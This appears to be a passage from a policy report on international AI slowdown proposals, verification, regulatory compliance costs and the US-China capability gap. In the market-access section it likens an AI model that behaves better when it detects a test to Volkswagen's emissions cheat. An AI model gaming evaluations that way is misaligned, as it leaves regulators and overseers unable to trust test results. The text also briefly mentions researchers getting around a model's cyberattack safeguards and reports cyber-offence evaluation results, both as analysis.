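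Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else did. They also argue against waiting until the danger is obvious, because once a model is dangerous or can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. They wrote this in November 2025. Seven months later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so the treaty might already need the more intrusive controls that its drafters hoped to avoid.

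They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement in stages.

### A cap on data centres

Governments could instead agree to cap the capacity of new data centres. Inspectors could check compliance without knowing what each chip was doing, and much of the evidence would be visible from space, because a site that uses hundreds of megawatts needs power lines, substations and large cooling systems. A government that cheated would gain computing power to train bigger models or run more AI researchers. It would struggle to hide a single huge site, but might get away with building many small ones or renting capacity in a country outside the agreement.

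The companies that build data centres and make chips would lose business, and customers would pay more for scarce computing. But AI could still advance. A company could move chips from serving customers to research, and if the computing needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a fixed stock of chips can do nine times as much after two years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, prefers to cap the computing that companies devote to AI research. This would spare their customers, but inspectors would again have to find out how the chips were being used.

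A cap on new capacity would also preserve the large American lead in computing power. China would be unlikely to accept that lead as permanent, so it would probably agree only to a cap that let it add more capacity than the United States.

### Entry to a large market

A country or bloc with many customers can require all AI sold there to meet a safety standard. It does not need to wait for foreign governments to agree, because foreign companies must meet the standard or lose those sales. Domestic companies face no disadvantage at home, since the same standard applies to their foreign competitors, but they may lose sales elsewhere to companies that ignore it. Customers also pay higher prices and wait longer for new products. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used trade restrictions in a similar way.

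A company that cheats gains the sales without paying for the safety work. Regulators can demand documents and test the product, but tests can be fooled. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers helped expose the fraud by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model that behaves better when it detects a test would present the same problem, and regulators would have to watch how it behaved in ordinary use.

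The larger weakness is that the standard applies only to products on sale. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research, or an army that uses one to plan operations, does not need access to anyone's market. This method can therefore make commercial AI safer but does little about a military race.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. They went a little further during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by China's state news agency, describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the channel too, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), which reports few other breakthroughs at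 the summit. According to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Both governments announced the channel, so they almost certainly agreed to it, but Xinhua mentions no signed document. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation through the channel might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel does not limit what either country may build.

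The evidence for the next agreement is thinner. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That is one official's account of a conversation, and it does not specify how much involvement is required. A human might approve every target or only switch the system on, and an outside observer could not easily tell which. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments confirmed it in writing.

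Washington's most formal step that autumn was a voluntary accord that Trump presented to American AI companies on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Because the accord is voluntary, it gives China no assurance that American companies will slow down.

### The Chinese reading

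Many Chinese commentators see American proposals for a slowdown as a way to keep the United States ahead. China's commerce ministry took that view of Amodei's September essay. Suspicion had begun earlier, with Anthropic's offer in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before that offer. Marcus drew the same connection, so doubts about Anthropic's motives are not confined to China.

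Amodei's own terms give Beijing a better reason for suspicion. He wants to keep export controls alongside any coordination, so China would have to slow down while accepting both second place and a shortage of chips.

Even an agreement that treated both countries alike could favour the leader. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries halve their speed. China now needs twelve months to reach where the United States is today, so the American lead, measured in months, has doubled. A fixed ceiling has the opposite effect, because China can catch up while the United States waits. So Americans who want to keep their lead will prefer a shared speed limit, while Chinese officials who want to close the gap will prefer a ceiling.

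A bargain might need to compensate reluctant countries. Scher and colleagues would offer them security and access to computing for permitted uses. A similar offer, with inspectors monitoring the chips, might make a speed limit more acceptable to China, but the United States would have to relax the controls that Amodei wants to tighten. China also has an interest in exaggerating its suspicion, since it would gain if American companies slowed down and it promised nothing in return. But its leaders have shown some concern about the danger. During his September visit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

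### Whether waiting is a decision to race

If every country waits for the others, all of them keep racing, just as they would if they had rejected restraint. A conditional offer can also be an excuse, since a company can sign a statement about the need to slow down, then release its next model on schedule and blame its rivals.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

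Lifland thinks an agreement is necessary because making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead. He estimates that even Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

An opening pause would be more convincing than a speech because the United States would risk part of its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that lead at six months, so a three-month pause would use up half of it if China carried on. Beijing might take the pause as a sign of good faith, or just as three months in which to catch up. Lifland's plan limits the loss by letting the United States resume, but American officials would have to recognise in time that the talks were failing, and China would have good reason to prolong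 them.

Building the means of verification now is a cheaper way for supporters of conditional restraint to avoid merely waiting, and it is what the July signatories requested. Research on monitoring chips does not require any company to delay a model, and it shortens the time between a decision to slow down and a working agreement. Suppose the research cost $1 billion and had one chance in a thousand of making possible an agreement that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At the value of life used earlier, the expected benefit to Americans alone would be about $4.8 billion. These odds are invented, but the research would still pay for itself if they were several times worse.

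The nuclear test ban offers some encouragement. Although the treaty never took legal effect, its members built a worldwide monitoring network that detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. AI is harder to monitor because a training run produces no seismic signal. Delay also makes monitoring harder because, as Scher and colleagues point out, more chips will spread to more places and governments may begin to build secret facilities.

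Verification mechanisms would weaken one excuse for refusing to sign an agreement, that nobody could check whether the other side was keeping its word. They would not by themselves give either government a reason to sign. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily before the US government gets involved.

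## Whether early rules handicap or help the country that adopts them

Waiting for other countries makes sense only if going first is costly. According to two theories, it might cost little or even bring a net gain. In one, companies also follow a strict country's rules when they operate abroad, so that country's own firms soon compete on equal terms. In the other, strict rules push companies into innovations that make up for the expense of complying.

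### The Brussels effect

The first theory comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can set standards for much of the world without any other government's consent. A foreign company must follow European rules on what it sells in Europe. If making two versions of a product costs more than making one, it will follow those rules everywhere. It may then lobby its own government to impose them on competitors that still have lower costs.

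When American companies follow the same rules as European ones, the main benefit to Europe is the removal of a handicap. A German company gains an advantage over an American competitor only if it adapted to the rules sooner or more cheaply.

In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The market is too large for companies to ignore.
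2. The government has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. It wants strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital.
5. Companies do better with one version of their product for the whole world.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The EU has about 450 million people, most of them well off by world standards. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI two years before the AI Act became law. They expected companies to comply rather than leave because of the market's size.

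The large American developers have stayed in the EU and Britain, but they sometimes delay or withhold a model there. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7 per cent. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. Europeans had to wait for the best model of the day only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. European programmers could already use that model through Anthropic's developer interface.

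The EU has strong enforcement powers but little practice in using them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Yet the EU had to wait three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*). OpenAI was quicker to offer one of its own (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

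The EU wants strict rules, but its duties on frontier models include little that the more careful companies oppose. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei requested in September had been European law since August 2025. A rule that such companies already accept can spread easily, but adopting it changes less.

The fourth condition holds for sales but not for development, which a company can move elsewhere. The AI Act may reach further than companies assume. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it can cover models a company never releases to the public. Even so, a company with no business in Europe would have little to fear from a European fine.

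Whether companies offer the same version everywhere depends on which part of the product a rule affects. Hardly any company would train a second frontier model just for Europe, so a rule that changes training would affect users everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung make a similar point about any change that developers have to build in early. Features are much easier to switch off by country. According to DW, Apple said in the summer of 2024 that it would delay three AI features in the EU, and Meta said it would withhold an advanced Llama model. A European rule requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities could therefore protect Americans too, while a European right to opt out of data collection might protect only Europeans.

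Other governments can also copy EU law outright. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from an American think tank, notes that countries from Colombia to South Korea have adopted European-style privacy rules. It objects that the EU uses access to its market to spread rules that fit poorly elsewhere and that local people never voted for. But a government that wants others to follow its AI rules would find the same pattern encouraging. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to borrow more from Europe on AI than the United States would.

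### The Porter hypothesis

The economist Michael Porter suggested in 1991 that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. He and Claas van der Linde developed the idea in 1995. A company under pressure to pollute less may find a process that also saves fuel or materials. Economists distinguish a weak version, in which well-designed rules prompt innovation, from a strong version, in which the innovation more than covers the cost of complying.

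If the strong version is right and the new process saves money, why did the company need a law to make it look for one? One answer is that, like the AI firms in Choi and colleagues' model, each company may wait for another to go first and make the mistakes. When a rule applies to all of them, no company can keep waiting for the others.

Porter and van der Linde also thought a country could gain by regulating before others. Its companies pay more at first, but they learn to make clean products that foreign companies will need once their own governments adopt similar rules.

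Safety work on AI has sometimes brought this kind of benefit. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make it less harmful. People preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. But no law required that work, and companies do not need a law to make them do safety work they already expect to be profitable.

The best evidence on whether early rules handicap or help a country comes from environmental regulation of manufacturing. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews studies of what happened to companies under stricter and looser rules, and excludes forecasts. The effects on trade are tiny. Across 42 countries and 62 manufacturing sectors, a 10 per cent wider gap in energy prices between two countries raised imports by 0.2 per cent.

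Some effects within the United States are larger. Under the Clean Air Act, counties with dirty air face stricter rules than those with clean air. In a study with 1.2 million observations of factories, polluting plants in the strict counties were 4.8 per cent less productive, with almost all of the fall in the first year. Another study estimated that the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, less than 0.5 per cent of American employment. Some of those jobs probably moved to cleaner counties.

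Strict rules appear more likely to drive companies away when companies can avoid them by moving a short distance. Within New York State, strict counties attracted 63 per cent fewer relocating plants, while a comparison between whole states found no systematic effect on where companies built new ones. A company that moves only a few miles can more easily keep its workforce and suppliers. By that logic, an AI law in one American state is more likely to drive companies out than a national law, unless the state law binds everyone who does business there.

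Dechezleprêtre and Sato found good support for the weak version of Porter's hypothesis, which says that environmental rules lead companies to innovate. Companies in the EU's carbon market, for example, increased their low-carbon innovation by 30 per cent relative to a control group. They found little support for the strong version, which says that this innovation more than pays for the rules, because it reduced the cost of the rules without eliminating it. They also knew of no study that had tested whether a country gains in the long run by regulating first.

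Some of the benefit of clean inventions goes to other companies, which can build on them without having paid for them. Published research on AI safety would spread in the same way, so it would not help the United States stay ahead.

Regulation can benefit the public as well as impose costs on industry. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, a brief by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014), puts the health benefits of the Clean Air Act at roughly a hundred times its cost in lost employment.

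### What Europe's privacy law did to companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may be a better guide to the effects of early AI rules than the example of cement works, which have little in common with AI companies. The GDPR has restricted how companies collect and use personal data since 25 May 2018, and it affects many of the companies that now build AI.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, examined venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019. They compared the change in Europe after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect with the change in the United States, so that a worldwide boom or slump would not distort the result. The number of European deals led by American investors fell by about 21 per cent relative to deals in American companies, and the amount invested fell by 13 per cent.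 Deals by European investors also fell by about 13 per cent, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. The declines were largest for new companies and those that relied on data.

Some American investors stayed by joining deals that Europeans led. The chance of a deal with investors from both sides of the Atlantic rose by about 37 per cent, which offset part of the decline.

This method can exaggerate Europe's loss. If the GDPR moves ten deals from Berlin to Boston, Europe has ten fewer and the United States ten more, so the gap widens by twenty. An earlier study by three of the same economists partly addresses this concern, because it found a large fall relative to the rest of the world as well as the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. Someone worried about competition would care about the wider gap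 anyway. But the data end about nineteen months after the law took effect, so they cannot show whether investors came back once they understood the rules.

A more dramatic result is much less reliable. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied in *Response* that Google was clearing old and poor-quality apps out of its store at the time. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared in a single day more than a month before the law took effect. There was no similar collapse in Apple's store, which they treat as a natural control group. Google had also changed how it reviewed apps and ranked them in searches, which could account for some of the fall in new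 ones. The GDPR may well have driven out some apps, but we cannot tell how many from these figures.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), by Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, compared companies in 61 countries by how much they dealt with European customers. Greater exposure to the GDPR lowered profits by about 8 per cent and sales by about 2 per cent. Small technology companies did worst, and the largest ones showed no clear loss.

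The GDPR applies to any company with European customers, including an American firm selling in France. It therefore handicaps European companies mainly because more of their customers are European. It also seems to favour big companies over small ones, as David Sacks fears AI rules would.

GovAI counted 68 cases in which AI releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and Britain. It tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation, mainly data protection law such as the GDPR. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

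Britain kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU but had fewer delays than the EU did. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI. Companies may care about predictability as much as strictness. A government that wants to regulate first could therefore reduce the disadvantage by explaining early what it expects.

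### What compliance costs

Most estimates of the AI Act's compliance costs concern high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's price. A company without a quality management system would need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, which could take a sixth of a year's revenue at a start-up with sales of €2 million.

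The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, predicted that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's figures, objected that the estimate misused those figures. Their highest figure, an added cost of 17 per cent, applied only to high-risk systems whose makers had taken none of the required steps. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 per cent of the European market. If the share is 10 per cent, an added cost of 17 per cent on those systems comes to 1.7 per cent of all AI spending.

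California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Reliable figures for the cost of complying are scarce. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked several AI models how long a company would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill. They estimated between 1,070 and 2,810 hours for the first year. These are guesses, and the bill was stricter at the time, but they are a reasonable starting point for SB 53 because the final RAISE Act closely resembles it.

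SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its top speed would take about 56 million hours to perform that many, which would cost about $110 million at a rent of $2 an hour. At $200 an hour, 2,810 hours of compliance work would cost $562,000, adding roughly 0.5 per cent to the training bill. For comparison, American factories spent about 0.4 per cent of their turnover on environmental compliance in 2005.

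The AI Act requires more than SB 53, including model evaluations and measures to reduce the risks they reveal. If complying with it cost ten times as much, or $5.6 million, that would be about 5 per cent of the cost of the same training run. Training costs are also rising quickly. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The cost of paperwork and testing is therefore a weak reason for a frontier developer to leave a large market. Most small companies do not train frontier models, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

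### Europe's law and its partial retreat

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates high-risk uses more heavily than ordinary ones. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, report that this threshold was a compromise between negotiators who wanted 10^24 and those who wanted 10^26.

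In September 2024, a month after the EU's AI Act came into force, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi published *The Future of European Competitiveness*. He had written the report at the European Commission's request. He found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology firms were European. Nearly 30 per cent of the European start-ups that had reached a value of $1 billion since 2008 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. He blamed the problem partly on overlapping digital laws, and also on scarce capital and a market still divided by national borders. A year later he called for a pause in the rules on high-risk AI.

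EU lawmakers largely agreed. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a week after the amendment took effect.

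Opponents of early regulation can reasonably cite this retreat as a sign that European leaders came to share their fears. It is much weaker evidence of what the rules would have cost, because the EU postponed them before any company had to comply. Companies still had to prepare, and some may have invested elsewhere in anticipation, but nobody has measured how many. The postponement also penalised companies that had spent money to be ready on time.

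### American rules without a federal safety law

California's SB 1047, which Chun and colleagues describe as arguably the strictest AI regulation of its time, would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly out of concern for the state's AI industry. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. That law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

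New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for such reports, and repeat offenders will face fines of up to $3 million. Its duties have not begun, so its effects cannot be judged yet. California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. That is mildly reassuring, though companies rarely move within a year, and leaving California would not necessarily free them from its law.

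The harshest American restriction, the order against Claude Fable 5, came from a federal government that opposes strict AI rules. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Anthropic had to suspend the model for everyone to comply. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stop users from getting help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to such tricks, and that Fable's safeguards were better than those of any earlier model.

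The government lifted the restriction after a couple of weeks. Days before the release, President Trump had signed the executive order that asks companies to let the government see new models 30 days before the public does. Thirty days of testing might have uncovered the weakness in time, although testing can miss flaws.

The episode weakens the assumption that a country without a safety law leaves its companies free. Anthropic lost its best product overnight under an export law, and there was no published standard it could have met in advance. Its customers in other countries learned that the US government could cut off a service they depended on. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the words "wake-up call" in its headline. GovAI found no case in the first five months of 2026 of a company withholding a publicly released model from Europe. It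 suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

In October 2026 six AI companies accepted Trump's voluntary accord. The accord costs little to comply with, but it does little to help a company that wants to be more careful than its competitors, because they can follow it as loosely as they like.

### China went early and Britain waited

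China had binding rules on AI before the EU did. Its rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch off personalised suggestions and require companies with influence over public opinion to register their algorithms with the government. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, a few months before those on generative AI. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow the state's limits on speech, and many need a security assessment before they launch.

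Early regulation did not stop China from developing competitive AI. Chinese authorities had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, and a month later DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models on several tests.

China's record shows that a country can regulate consumer AI services early and remain a strong competitor, but it is weaker evidence for safety rules than it may seem. China's measures on generative AI exempt research and products that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory can train whatever it likes. Much of the compliance work concerns political content. Beijing also weakened its first draft of the measures, and it supports the industry with money and cheap electricity. Chinese developers might have done even better without the rules.

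*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how successive British governments, by contrast, left AI to existing regulators and advertised this as "pro-innovation". After ChatGPT appeared, Britain set up a government institute to test advanced models and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, but it passed no law on frontier development. The government elected in 2024 promised such a law but had not delivered it a year later.

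Britain has held off regulating AI for longer than its European neighbours without pulling well ahead of them in frontier AI, which suggests that regulating late does not give a country a large advantage. It has more AI talent than most of them, but it already did before their policies diverged. Its most important AI company, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. Britain's restraint may have attracted some investment, but it has not produced an independent developer that rivals the American leaders.

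### Why Europe is behind

Regulation may have widened Europe's gap with the United States in AI, but it did not create it. Europe trailed long before the AI Act, whose first duties did not apply until February 2025. According to Draghi, American organisations developed about 70 per cent of the important general-purpose models since 2017. But the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so investors had nearly four years to anticipate those duties, and the GDPR predated even that proposal.

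Lack of capital is a more convincing cause. Jia and colleagues note that over the past decade venture investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. A developer that needs several hundred million dollars for one training run therefore has far fewer potential investors in Europe. European venture investment would have to more than triple to match the American share of GDP, so reversing the whole 13 per cent fall that Jia and colleagues measured in American-led investment would make only a small difference.

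The European market is also not fully unified. A company expanding from France to Poland has to deal with another language and different company, employment and tax laws. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of about 44 per cent on goods and 110 per cent on services. Some of these barriers are regulations, and a single European law can lower them by replacing 27 national ones. The AI Act may therefore help a small company expand across Europe even though it raises the cost of starting up.

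Britain helps to separate the effect of AI law from the effects of market size and capital. It regulates AI more lightly than the EU, but its companies have a smaller home market and less capital than American ones. They have had difficulty reaching the frontier, as one would expect if market size and capital matter more than AI law. This inference is reasonable but tentative, because there are so few jurisdictions to compare.

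### Limits on pace are a different matter

All of this evidence concerns rules that let development continue. The table compares the main ones.

| Rule | Main duty on a frontier developer | Can officials use it to block a model? | Limit on the pace of development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | Yes | None |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | No | None |
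| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | No | None |
| China's measures on generative AI | Pass a security assessment before some public launches | Yes | None |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Offer new models for review, voluntarily | No | None |
| White House accord | Police itself, voluntarily | No | None |

There is fairly encouraging evidence that duties to publish, report and test do not put a country at much of a disadvantage. Complying costs little compared with a frontier training run, and the countries that adopted these duties early have kept their access to nearly all the leading models. A large developer can also do most of the work while it trains the model, so compliance need not take extra time. The main dangers are high fixed costs for small companies and vague rules that leave everyone unsure what is required.

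Giving a regulator the power to block a model is riskier, because a slow regulator can delay a launch by months. But the delay affects sales more than research. While Baidu waited for Chinese approval of its chatbot, its engineers could keep improving it. The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus in Europe did not stop Anthropic from working on its next model.

A limit on pace would slow the research itself, and hiring more staff could not make up the time. If a new model would add $4 billion a year to a company's sales, a 90-day delay would lose the company about $1 billion, more than 1,700 times the $562,000 estimated above for a year's compliance with a transparency law. The sales figure is invented, but the two costs would be far apart on almost any assumption. Only foreign rivals could take those sales, because domestic rivals would be under the same limit. How much a country would lose by slowing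 its own developers therefore depends on how close foreign rivals are and how quickly they would advance in the meantime.

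## Whether a slower leader would be overtaken, and whether the world would be safer

The American developers' closest foreign rivals are Chinese, and most independent estimates from 2026 put them four to eight months behind. How long American developers could slow down before losing that lead depends largely on how much of China's progress comes from copying American models.

### How far ahead the United States is

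Analysts measure the lead in months by giving the same tests to models from both countries, then finding when the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scored about 144.6 on it, and Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.3 that July, which put China about four months behind. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

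The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on 1 May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, based on nine tests in five fields. In July, CAISI (2026) judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 similar overall to an OpenAI model from December 2025.

| Chinese model | Released | American model of similar ability | Released | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
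| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 6 months |

The gap grows by a day for each day the follower goes without releasing a better model, then drops suddenly when it releases one. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) therefore calculates the gap for each day from January to late May 2026. It compares the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with the best model of any kind. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the result is a rough guide to China's position.

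The four-month gap in the title may be an underestimate. Epoch AI counts two models as level unless one is significantly better, which shortens the measured gap. The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months.

Analysts also disagree about the trend. CAISI thinks the American lead is growing. The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and points out that the lead has stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's independent index. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the lead at roughly seven months and thinks it may be widening. DeepSeek's engineers estimated in their V4 paper that they were three to six months behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that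 the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect.

All these estimates use release dates, which probably understate the lead. A forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, begins by claiming that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, matched an Anthropic model only two months older. A reply points out that Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model in February but had not released it, and puts the true gap at about six months.

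The American lead in computing power is larger. In Epoch's 2025 count of supercomputers, the United States had about five times China's capacity. The gap in chip production is wider still. According to one analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, Huawei is expected to produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Chinese companies also use American chips, so they have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests.

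### The reaction to Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding (the parts of a program that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described shock in Silicon Valley, where estimates of a six- to twelve-month American lead had reassured people. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up.

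Moonshot's own results were more modest. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 also did much worse on the hardest mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved only about 39 per cent of the problems in one expert-level set.

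The most useful evidence for governments is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The study tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can already break into a small, badly defended network once someone gives it a way in.

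After K3, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects cut his estimate of the gap to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and probably six. AISI had already estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten in early 2025. K3 therefore narrowed a gap that was already closing in some fields, but did not erase the lead.

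Some of the alarm came from quoting the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap for June at 6 per cent, as ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026) report in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. Such percentages are hard to interpret. K3 led Fable 5 by 3 per cent in the front-end coding test, with 1,679 points to 1,631. If that test uses the chess-style scale usual in such rankings, people would prefer K3's work about 57 times in 100. That does not show how many months ahead Moonshot is, even at front-end coding.

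### Anthropic's forecast

Two months before K3 came out, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies could secure a far longer lead. It describes two futures. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres and prevents distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Washington does little and China stays only a few months behind.

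Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, which would hold back its cheaper competitors and stop them from copying its products. Some of its evidence is also second-hand, including the Huawei figure above and an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

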